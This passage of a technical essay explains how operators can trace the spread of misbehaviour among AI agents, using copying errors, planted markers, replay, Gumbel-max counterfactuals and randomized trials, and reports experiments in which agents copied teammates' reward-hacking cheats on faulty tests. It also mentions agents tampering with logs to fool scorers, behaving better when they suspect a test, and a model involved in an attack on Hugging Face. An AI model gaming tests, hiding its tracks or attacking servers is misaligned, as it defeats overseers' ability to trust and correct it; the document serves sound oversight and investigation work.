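Agent 41 also has the wrong number of files, and agent 58 the wrong job. If agent 58 had copied agent 41's note, it would have had to turn 221 back into 212. If agent 41 had copied agent 58's, it would have had to turn 8861 back into 8816. It is simpler to suppose that each copied the common source and made one new mistake. Agent 23's note contains the wrong time and no other mistake, which is exactly what the common source must have looked like. So agent 23 may have written the source, or it may have copied a note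 that no longer exists. The tree looks like this:

- common source (14:02)
  - agent 23 (no new mistake)
  - agent 41 (221 files)
  - agent 58 (job 8861)

Agent 17's note contains no mistakes, so its place in the tree is uncertain. The common source may be a miscopy of that note, or agent 17 may have found the folder independently. If agent 17 wrote its note last, it cannot have started the chain, but it may have read another agent's note and corrected the time.

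A read log could overturn part of this tree. If it shows that agent 58 opened only agent 41's note, then agent 58 probably counted the files itself and corrected the number, which takes one command. Agents can check facts about their surroundings far more easily than a medieval copyist could check the text of Seneca, so the best details for tracing are ones an agent can't verify.

The tree also depends on the wrong time having arisen only once. If a scheduling page wrongly showed 14:02 and the three agents each copied it from there, their shared mistake would be evidence of a common cause in the environment.

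### The same words without contact

Scholars should use a shared mistake to group manuscripts only if it is highly unlikely to have arisen twice independently, according to *Error, conjunctive*, an entry in an online lexicon for manuscript scholars. Mistakes shared by copies of one model often fail this test. The studies of correlated errors found that separate runs can give the same wrong sequence of eight colors or converge on the same faulty fix. The themes of consciousness and resonance in the "mind virus" prompts are another case of convergence without copying, since they appeared even without selection for spread.

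An investigator can allow for this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how often agents produce a piece of text after reading it with how often they produce it anyway:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | read it) / P(match | did not read it).

Suppose a phrase appears in the work of 90 percent of the agents that read a certain note and 30 percent of those that did not. Finding the phrase in an agent's work then only triples the odds that the agent got it from the note. If the phrase were instead an arbitrary string that unexposed agents produce once in 10,000 times, finding it would multiply those odds by 9,000. The table uses starting odds of 1 to 4, the investigator's assumed estimate before looking at the text.

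| | Ordinary phrase | Arbitrary string |
|---|---|---|
| Appears among readers | 90% | 90% |
| Appears among non-readers | 30% | 0.01% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 9,000 |
| Probability that the agent read the note, before the match | 20% | 20% |
| Probability after the match | 43% | 99.96% |

Strictly, these are the odds that the agent read the note, not that it copied from it. If readers were otherwise like non-readers, a third of those who used the ordinary phrase (30 of every 90) would have used it without reading the note, but almost none of those who used the arbitrary string would have.

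Even if only 5 percent of readers repeat the string, a match still multiplies the odds by 500. But the string's absence then means very little, because 95 percent of readers would not have repeated it.

Several matches are not always stronger evidence than one. Five unrelated phrases, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 243 (3⁵). But if copies that come up with one of the phrases independently tend to come up with all five, the five together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

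Checking many strings also produces coincidental matches. Suppose 999 agents never read a note, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a given string from it. The expected number of accidental matches is about 0.1. If the investigator checks 200 such strings, it rises to about 20, so a few matches in a large search are weak evidence of copying unless they involve the same agents repeatedly.

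Even a certain match shows only that text passed from one agent to another. An agent that had already decided to open the folder might copy a command from another agent's note to save time. Opening the folder counts as contagion only if the agent would not have done it without the note.

### Choosing details and planting markers

Investigators should look for arbitrary details, such as a misspelled file name, an unnecessary option in a command or a strange ordering of steps. A detail that suits the task is weak evidence of copying because other agents would probably choose it too. For example, many agents will use the obvious command for listing a folder.

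A string that looks arbitrary to a person may be one the model is especially likely to produce. This may be why 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents used the same branch name. To find out how unusual a string is, an operator can give the same task to isolated copies of the agent and count how many produce it. The copies need the same files, web pages and error messages as the original agents, since any of these could contain the string.

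If none of 300 isolated copies produces the string, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 90 percent of the agents that read the string repeat it, the investigator could then claim a likelihood ratio of at least 90. Claiming a ratio of 9,000 would take about 30,000 isolated copies without a match.

Random markers avoid this expense if the operator adds them before anything goes wrong. The software that stores agents' notes could add 16 random hexadecimal digits to each one. An agent that had never seen a given marker would have about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of writing it. Wu and colleagues used newly created markers in the same way to test the path between containers.

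The software could also add a different marker each time an agent opens a note. If agent 58's context contains the marker the software gave agent 41, the text reached agent 58 through agent 41, even if nobody logged the route. Each reading adds an artificial mutation, so the operator avoids the difficulty outbreaker had when nothing changed from one case to the next.

Markers can trace only copied text. An agent that explains an exploit in its own words leaves the marker out, so a missing marker doesn't rule out influence. Searching everything an agent has read finds more markers than searching what it wrote, because an agent may act on a note without repeating any of it. The operator should keep the list of markers where agents can't edit it.

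Source labels, such as "written by agent 17 at 10:05", are easier to read but may change how agents behave. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it nearly immune to the planted ideas. A label that names another agent might also make the agent reading it more cautious, or more deferential if training has taught it to follow other agents. If the operator wants to measure how agents normally respond to each other, hidden labels in the delivery log are safer than visible ones.

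### Automated tracing in agent logs

Reading thousands of transcripts for matching details is slow, and researchers have tried to automate a related task called failure attribution, in which a program reads the log of a team of agents that failed and names the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best of the paper's three methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The reasoning models tested, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were also too inaccurate for practical use, though both are now old and current models may do better.

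*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because a program that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent if that agent took both steps. An investigator tracing copying needs the step, because a bad note written at step 40 cannot have influenced another agent that misbehaved at step 30.

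The more recent *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better results than methods based on language models at finding the step in Who&When, in 79 percent less time than the fastest of them. It does not ask a language model to reason through the log, which Zhu thinks often contains too much irrelevant material. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse on long logs, the kind that a fleet of agents working for days would produce.

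Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the cause of a failure. *DCFA* defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If one agent misreads a number at step 3, and another, at step 9, skips the only check that would have caught it, the agent that misread the number is to blame under the first definition, and the agent that skipped the check is to blame under the second. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several agents and steps may qualify even under a single definition, which is the problem of overdetermination again.

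These programs are also poorly suited to telling contagion from a common cause, because they look for one agent and one step responsible for a team's failure at a shared task. If 40 agents cheated because a test program printed the location of the answers, a program that has to identify one agent as the cause will still do so, probably choosing one that cheated early. Before using such a program on a fleet, an operator could test it on isolated copies that had all met the same trigger. Any chain of influence it reported among them would be false, since the copies could not have influenced one another.

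## Replaying an agent's run with the suspected message removed

An operator can often test what an agent would have done in other circumstances, while a program that reads a log can only infer it. Replay means running an agent again from a saved point with one input changed or removed. Here, the operator restores the agent to the moment before it read the suspected message, removes the message and lets the agent continue. Epidemiologists have no such test because they cannot return a person to the time before exposure.

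Researchers who study agent failures still rarely replay runs. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had two language model coders classify 41 papers on the subject. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state from the middle of a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about why an agent failed needs this kind of test, because a person or model reading a finished transcript cannot tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it.

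### What the operator has to save

A faithful replay needs the exact version of the model, since a developer may change the model without changing its name. It also needs the full context as the model read it. Agent software often condenses a long history into a summary. If so, the operator should restore the summary, not the original text. Finally, the replay needs a record of the sampling settings (such as temperature), the result of every tool call, and the state of the environment (files, accounts, running programs and clock).

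*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes one way to rebuild a run from such a record. The operator restarts the agent software from the beginning. Each time it calls the model or a tool, the replay software returns the recorded result if the call matches the record and stops if it doesn't. At the chosen step the operator makes the change, and the run continues live from there. Returning the recorded reply to a command that saves a file does not save the file, so the environment has to be copied separately.

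That copy can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots at 24 points in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, with a fixed program instead of a language model choosing the actions. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5 percent, and at 20 points when it was 20 percent. The snapshots had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy started from the same wrong place. Once the snapshots included that position, the copies matched the original at all 24 points. The final score was the same either way, so an operator who compared only final scores would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to replay runs unchanged first and report how often the result matches the original.

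Agents may also interfere with the records needed for a replay. Greenblatt (2026), whose organization Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs while attempting to trick the software that scored them. An operator should keep those records where agents can't write to them.

The replay also has to run in a sealed environment, because an agent that attacked another company's servers may well attack them again. The operator has to imitate those servers, and any difference between the imitations and the real ones could also explain a change in the agent's behavior.

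### Why one replay proves little

Suppose agent 23 read a note and cheated, then behaved well when the operator reran it without the note. If the agent had a 50 percent chance of cheating with the note, about half the replays that kept the note would also have gone well, so the single good run is weak evidence that the note mattered.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

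The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 gets lost, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the order depends on how many requests the server handles together in one batch, which varies with how many other people are using it. Many people had blamed parallel cores for finishing in an unpredictable order. A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but an agent that writes many thousands of tokens will probably meet many such near-ties.

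Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new software was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds on its first version and 42 after an improvement, compared with 26 on the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the same idea into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Customers of a commercial service still cannot count on identical answers. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models do not even let the user set the temperature. Shah's replay software therefore reports how often the replayed agent chose the same action as the original. A model on the operator's own machine, handling one request at a time from a fixed random seed,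 replayed exactly.

Repeating a run exactly helps the operator check that everything has been restored. It does not show how strongly a note affects an agent, because a run at temperature zero is only one run, and the original agent may have run at a higher temperature.

### Counting over many replays

The operator can instead rerun the agent many times with the message and many times without it, and compare how often it misbehaves. The usual formula for the number of runs in each group is

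n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the rate of misbehavior without the message and p₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. Telling a rate of 5 percent from one of 40 percent takes 19 runs per group, while telling 5 percent from 10 percent takes about 430.

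The formula is an approximation that somewhat underestimates the runs needed when groups are small. With 19 runs each, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would detect the difference between 5 and 40 percent only about 68 percent of the time. Using 25 runs each would be safer and is still a small number. The unsafe histories that Wu and colleagues inserted raised the rate of harm by at least this much, from at most 5 percent on ordinary tasks to at least 40 percent. A weak influence is much harder to establish for one agent, though it could still matter in a large fleet.

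The original run should not count toward the group with the message. The operator is investigating that agent because it misbehaved, so including the run would make the message look more harmful than it was.

The operator can learn about a whole fleet from a few replays of each agent. In the earlier answer-folder example, 78 agents read agent 17's note and 39 of them cheated. Replaying each of the 78 once with the note and once without it takes 156 runs, and about 39 agents should cheat with the note and one without it. The operator has to include the readers that behaved well, because replaying only the cheaters would select the agents most inclined to cheat.

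When an agent has read many messages, the operator may not know which one to remove. Shah's method reruns the agent from each step in turn, so the agent makes that decision and every later one again. An early step can look influential only because rerunning from it also reruns the later decision that mattered. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in a small artificial example where Shah had planted the cause, but Shah did not test it on real incidents.

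Replays can also mislead when the operator replaces a step with a better one instead of only removing it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) grades explanations of failed runs, each of which must name one step and a better action to take there. The software resets the environment, carries out that action, lets the agent continue, and records the fraction of several replays that succeed. This tests a repair well, but an action that gives the agent much of the solution might rescue the run even if the original step did no damage.

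### Holding the randomness fixed

Replay rates alone cannot establish whether a particular agent would have behaved well without the note in the original run. Suppose an agent cheats in 40 percent of replays with the note and 20 percent without it. If the note only ever pushes agents toward cheating, half of the runs that cheated with the note would have cheated anyway. If the note also deters some agents, it is possible that none of the runs that cheated with it would have cheated without it. The probability that the note made the difference in a run that cheated could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent.

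A possible solution is to reuse the original run's luck. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a known method of random choice called the Gumbel-max trick. For each option, the software draws a random number from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and adds it to the logarithm of the option's probability. It then picks the option with the highest total:

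choice = the option i with the largest value of log pᵢ + gᵢ.

This picks each option with exactly its assigned probability, but it separates the probabilities, which depend on what the agent has read, from the noise g, which does not. An operator who saves the noise can change the message and repeat the choice with the same noise. In the example, suppose the agent drew noise values of 1.10 for opening the folder and 0.30 for asking permission.

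| | Score for opening | Score for asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | log 0.4 + 1.10 = 0.18 | log 0.6 + 0.30 = −0.21 | opens |
| Without the note | log 0.2 + 1.10 = −0.51 | log 0.8 + 0.30 = 0.08 | asks |

This agent would not have opened the folder without the note. Had its noise for opening been 2.50, it would have opened the folder either way. Over many runs under this method, exactly half of the agents that cheated with the note would also have cheated without it.

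Oberst and Sontag show that the answer depends on the method of choosing, because different methods can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. No amount of data can show which method is right. They prefer Gumbel-max for its "counterfactual stability", which means that the choice stays the same unless a change makes some alternative more likely relative to the option that was chosen. They were studying hospital patients, whose bodies follow no known sampling method, so Gumbel-max is an assumption in that setting.

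The operator of a language model can decide how its sampler works. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a Gumbel-max sampler for two models with about eight billion weights each. It saves the state of the random number generator at each token so it can recreate the noise. Reusing the same random seed would not be enough, because removing a message changes the length of the input and can misalign the noise with the tokens.

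When an operator has not saved the sampling noise, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) can estimate it from the finished text. Many noise values could have produced the same words, so the method gives a range of alternative texts, and it assumes the sampler behaved like Gumbel-max. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to write variants of student texts that stay close to the original.

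Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story diverged after a few words. With the saved noise, it followed the original for several sentences, until Maeve wished for her lost love to return and the story ended happily instead of sadly. Across 2,000 questions, reusing the noise also kept answers closer to the originals. But once two texts diverge, the saved noise for the five-hundredth token is applied to a different word, so the method probably loses much of its advantage over an agent's long run.

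Reusing saved token noise can also mislead because the same token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. If it meets a lion instead, option 2 on the new list means confronting the animal. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to choose 2 again, although its first choice suggests it is cautious. The paper's method instead groups actions by meaning and carries over the type of action. In one test, the researchers altered a small model so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 40 percent of cases with saved token noise and in 4 percent with the paper's method. The method needs only the ability to sample from the model, but someone has to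 choose the categories. An obvious choice for an investigator would be whether an act was authorized.

All these methods also depend on a good copy of the agent's surroundings. In a simulation by Oberst and Sontag, a treatment policy for sepsis looked better than the doctors' policy but was worse. In the replays, patients who had died went home after the policy stopped their treatment, because the model of the hospital did not include blood sugar.

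### What to put in place of the message

Deleting a message leaves a gap that the agent may try to interpret. If an agent asks to open post 12 on a message board and gets an empty reply, it may conclude that the board is broken or that someone removed the post. The operator should instead show the agent what the board would have contained if nobody had written post 12.

The best replacement depends on which part of the message the operator suspects. Suppose the message reads, "Everyone is using the answers in kestrel-7, and here is the command."

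| Replacement | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The board as it would look without the note | The effect of the whole note |
| A harmless note of the same length from the same agent | The effect of what the note says |
| The same note without the command | The effect of knowing how |
| The same note without "everyone is using" | The effect of believing that others do it |
| The same words on an official help page | The effect of who seems to have written them |

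The apparent source of a text can greatly affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims about mathematics and logic and presented the same words either as the model's own thought or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Relabeling the claims raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. So if an operator pastes a suspected note into the agent's instructions instead of restoring the message board, the replay may test a quite different influence from the one in the original run.

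### Changes the message had already made

Removing a note from one agent's context does not remove the effect the note had on that agent through other agents' posts. Suppose agent 30 read agent 17's note and posted, "The folder works, I'm done." Agent 41 then read both posts and cheated. In replays, agent 41 might cheat 50 percent of the time with both posts, 45 percent with only agent 30's, and 1 percent with neither. Removing only agent 17's note would lower the rate by 5 points. But agent 30 would not have written its post without that note, so the note's full effect is 49 points.

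*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) studies ordinary conversations under a similar restriction. The method changes one of the model's earlier replies and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, although the user might have responded differently to the changed reply.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the smaller figure a direct effect, which measures the result of changing what the agent was shown while the rest of the world stays the same. To measure the total effect, the operator has to restart from a point before the note existed, or change the world to match the new history. Otherwise the agent may face a situation that could never have occurred, such as an unlocked folder with no record of anyone touching it. Restarting a fleet of 100 agents, with 25 repetitions of each of the two versions, would take 5,000 agent runs, while an operator who needs only the direct effect on agent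 41 would need 50.

Removing one message at a time also fails in overdetermined cases, where either of two messages would have been enough to cause the misbehavior. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, rerun failed tasks after changing single events and then pairs, using a map of the dependencies between events to avoid trying every combination. In a pilot with 24 cases and four agents, the method found every smallest set of changes that repaired the failure, averaging 10 model calls instead of 21. Changing only single events missed the cases that needed two changes. An agent that read 50 posts would have 1,225 pairs to test, so the operator will usually need the read log to narrow them down.

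### Agents that notice, and models that are gone

An agent may notice that something is wrong with a replay. The clock may show October when the agent's notes are from July, links may have stopped working, or an imitation server may respond too quickly. If the agent suspects a test, it may behave better than it did in the original run. The replays with and without the message would contain the same clues, so comparing them is still fair, but good behavior in both could hide a real effect of the message.

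Replaying the runs unchanged provides a partial check. If half the agents that read the note originally cheated, about half should cheat when the operator replays all of them. If only a tenth do, the replay has failed to reproduce something that affects cheating, whether or not the agents noticed. The operator can also search the transcripts for remarks about tests or simulations, although an agent could suspect a test without mentioning it.

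Replay is impossible without access to the model. Developers retire old models, and some incidents involve models that outsiders could never use, such as the internal research model that, by OpenAI's account, was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Testing a related model can still show whether the note persuades language models in general. But susceptibility varies so much between models that even if a newer model resists the note, the note may still have influenced the original agents. A developer that retires a model could keep a private copy of its weights and the software that ran it for as long as an investigation might need them.

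## Randomized experiments when agents influence one another

Replay starts from a run that has already gone wrong. An operator can also start fresh agents and randomly choose which ones are shown a suspect message. This removes the problem of homophily, because being stuck doesn't affect whether an agent is shown the message, and in a large trial the stuck agents will be split about evenly between the two groups.

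Ordinary randomized trials assume that the subjects do not affect each other. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) quotes a 1958 definition by the statistician Cox, under which units do not interfere if the observation on one is unaffected by the treatment the others receive. Contagion breaks this assumption, so the usual trial goes wrong in just the cases an operator wants to find.

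Suppose 1,000 agents share a message board, and 40 percent of them would normally cheat. The operator warns a random half. The warned agents cheat less and post fewer tips on cheating, so the unwarned agents have fewer tips to follow. If 10 percent of the warned agents and 25 percent of the unwarned agents cheat, the measured difference is 15 points. But the warnings also reduced cheating among the unwarned agents by 15 points, from 40 to 25 percent, and the comparison misses that benefit.

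The error can also hide harm. VanderWeele and colleagues describe a housing program that helped some families in poor neighborhoods move away. Those who stayed may have lost friends and support. The usual estimate subtracts the effect on families that did not get help from the effect on those that did, so the program could look good even if both groups ended up worse off.

Epidemiologists have known about this problem for a century. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, traces it to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 distinguished events whose frequency depends on how many individuals are already affected from events whose frequency does not.

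### Randomizing groups, then individuals

*Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) proposes a trial that randomizes twice. The researcher needs several groups that have no contact with each other. The researcher first randomly assigns each group the share of its members who will get the treatment, then randomly picks those members.

Let Ȳ(1, α) be the average rate of the outcome among treated members of groups where a share α gets the treatment, Ȳ(0, α) the rate among untreated members of the same groups, and Ȳ(α) the rate among all members. With a high share α and a low share β, the four effects are

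direct effect = Ȳ(0, α) − Ȳ(1, α),

indirect effect = Ȳ(0, β) − Ȳ(0, α),

total effect = Ȳ(0, β) − Ȳ(1, α),

overall effect = Ȳ(β) − Ȳ(α).

With this order of subtraction, a positive number means fewer bad outcomes. The direct effect compares treated and untreated members of the same groups. The indirect effect compares untreated members of the two kinds of group, so it measures only how treating others affected them. The total effect is the sum of these two, and the overall effect compares everyone under one policy with everyone under the other.

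Hudgens and Halloran illustrated the design with a hypothetical cholera vaccine trial based on real data. Three groups vaccinated 30 percent of their members and two vaccinated 50 percent. The table gives yearly cases per 1,000 people, averaged over groups with the same vaccination rate.

| Share vaccinated | Vaccinated members | Unvaccinated members | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.24 | 5.88 | 4.79 |
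| 50% | 1.77 | 3.06 | 2.41 |

The direct effect of the same vaccine is 3.6 cases per 1,000 in the groups with 30 percent coverage but only 1.3 in those with 50 percent. Unvaccinated people in the groups with higher coverage were already less exposed to cholera, so being vaccinated made less difference. The indirect effect of the higher coverage is 2.8 cases per 1,000, the total effect 4.1 and the overall effect 2.4. These figures are rough because there were only five groups. The indirect effect has a standard error of about 1.75, so the data are also compatible with no indirect effect.

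An indirect effect also appeared in Britain after a campaign vaccinated about 75 percent of children and adolescents against one type of meningitis bacterium. VanderWeele and colleagues report that cases among the unvaccinated fell from 4.08 to 1.36 per 100,000. But these rates come from two different years, and something else may have changed between them.

The indirect effect separates contagion from a common cause in a fleet of agents. Suppose the treatment is a better set of instructions. If agents with the old instructions cheat less when more of their teammates have the new ones, the teammates must be influencing them. If a broken test program is making each agent cheat separately, agents with the old instructions will cheat equally often however many of their teammates have the new ones. Randomly assigning the instructions makes it possible to distinguish these explanations, which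 Manski's equations could not do from a record of who cheated.

The direct effect can make a treatment look harmful even when it protects people from infection and makes them less infectious, according to *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention* (2018). Suppose agents work in pairs, and the operator warns one agent in each pair. Warned agents cheat unprompted 30 percent of the time and never post about it. Unwarned agents cheat unprompted 40 percent of the time and always post about it. If an agent that isn't already cheating reads such a post, it starts cheating 45 percent of the time if warned and 50 percent if not. The unwarned agents cheat 40 percent of the time, because their partners post nothing. The warned agents cheat about 43 percent of the time, because some of their partners post. The warning looks harmful, even though the cheating rate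 would be 52 percent if no agents were warned and 30 percent if all were. In large groups the distortion shrinks, because warned and unwarned members have nearly the same mix of teammates.

The design also assumes that only the share of treated members matters, not which members are treated. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers can estimate the effects without this assumption but cannot validly calculate how uncertain the estimates are. The assumption is doubtful for agents if a few of them write most of the notes that the rest read.

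### When groups overlap

Agents often do not fall into separate groups. If agent A reads B and C, and B reads C and D, then A's contacts overlap with B's. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that the contacts of people who use drugs also overlap, so much that the two-stage design may not be feasible.

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, handle influence between individuals with an exposure mapping, a rule that uses the full list of who got the treatment to assign each individual to one of a few conditions. Exposure here means a condition the experiment creates, whether or not there is a log of anyone reading anything. For example, an operator who plants a cheat in the notes of a random fifth of agents might classify each agent by whether it can open the notes of at least one agent given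 the cheat.

Agents with more contacts are more likely to meet that condition. An agent that can open three agents' notes has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³), and one that can open ten has an 89 percent chance. The operator ran the lottery and so knows these chances exactly. Weighting each agent by the inverse of its chance makes the comparison fair. Agents that can open nobody's notes have no chance of exposure and have to be left out.

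The method works only if the rule captures every way that the treatment of others matters. If two planted cheats persuade more agents than one does, the rule above is wrong, because it puts both cases in the same class. Aronow and Samii add that a mapping does not show how the influence reaches an agent. A planted note might sway an agent directly, or sway a teammate whose own cheating then sways the agent.

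### A cheat in the shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most extensive experiments of this kind on AI agents, with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents and six commercial models. That total counts an agent once for every round it worked, and about 80 percent of it comes from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and main analysis of each experiment in writing before running it.

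Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems from the ImpossibleBench benchmark, in which one test expects a wrong answer, so every correct program fails it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that singled out their inputs, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

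Of 60 agents working alone, 4 cheated (7 percent). Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so honest work was nearly always labeled "rejected". In the first round, 133 of 408 agents cheated (33 percent).

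The team agents that cheated in the first round had not read anything from a teammate, because the file was still empty. However, their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, a sentence the lone agents had not seen. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty file, 4 of 68 cheated. The first cheats therefore had a common cause, which was that sentence in the team agents' shared instructions.

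After that round, 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison is not randomized, because the teammates' behavior determined what was in the record. Some problems probably tempt agents more than others, and an accepted cheat suggests that the team has one of those. The 4 percent is also well below the 33 percent who cheated with an empty record. Either honest examples discourage cheating, or the teams in which nobody cheated had less tempting problems.

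In most later experiments, Vaid planted the record, often using the code of a real cheater from the team experiment, and changed one feature at a time. Each agent read a fixed file instead of interacting with live teammates, which also prevented interference between agents. Agents in different conditions were fresh copies working on the same problems, so only sampling and the planted record could make them differ. One such experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

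| Model | No cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When copies of gpt-4.1 saw one example of cheating, at least 90 percent of their cheating would not have happened without the example ((86 − 9)/86). For gpt-5.6-luna the figure is 54 percent, because so many of its copies cheated without seeing an example. Contagion and common cause both contributed, in proportions that depended on the model. Additional examples increased cheating less than they would have if each had acted independently. By the joint risk formula used earlier, 89 percent of gpt-5.6-terra copies should have cheated after seeing three examples, but 68 percent did. Some of its copies seem to resist however many examples they see.

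### Permission or method

A teammate's accepted cheat might act as permission by showing an agent what the system lets through. It might also give the agent a method, since every honest attempt fails the faulty test and the cheat is code that passes. Vaid's experiments with labels support both explanations.

Some results support permission as the explanation. Agents copied a cheat labeled accepted far more often than the same cheat with a rejected label, a reversed acceptance or no label. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid also searched a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for internal activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told cheating was allowed), agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49 and those that saw it without labels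 scored 0.35, but the confidence intervals overlap.

When Vaid removed the labels from an otherwise identical record, 74 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 when the labels were present. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record, 59 (34 percent) cheated anyway. Vaid lists no comparison group that saw no cheat in that experiment, so the 34 percent doesn't show how much seeing a cheat changed the agents' behavior.

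Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. An operator who tests a fleet with a message they wrote themselves may therefore underestimate how well a real one would spread. In the experiment with lone agents, every cheater wrote its own code even after seeing a working cheat, so a search for copied text like the one described earlier might have found nothing.

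### Warnings and new problems

Honest agents can also influence others. In one experiment, the record contained an unlabeled cheat, and 54 of 84 agents copied it. When an honest agent also posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 18 of 84 copied it. An encouraging message from the cheater made almost no difference (53 of 84), perhaps because the code had already had its full effect. With one cheater in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

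Warnings reduced cheating much less when the record showed the cheat as accepted, with 82 percent of warned agents cheating, compared with 20 percent when the same cheat had no label. The warning's placement also mattered, and copying stayed almost unchanged, at 78 of 84, when the warning was an honest agent's note inside the record, above that agent's own code.

Vaid also tested whether the influence outlasts the message. Agents first solved a problem while seeing a record that either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, then solved a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 percent of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so most of the influence disappeared with the conversation context.

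An investigator who read only the logs from the second problem would find agents with an empty record cheating at a high rate, and would probably blame a common cause, even though the influence occurred one task earlier.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabeled code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. In networks where the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent after three rounds. The warnings were assigned to whole networks, and agents within a network affect each other. Judging by the agent counts, there were four networks on each side, so the evidence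 is weaker than it would be from 764 independent agents per side.

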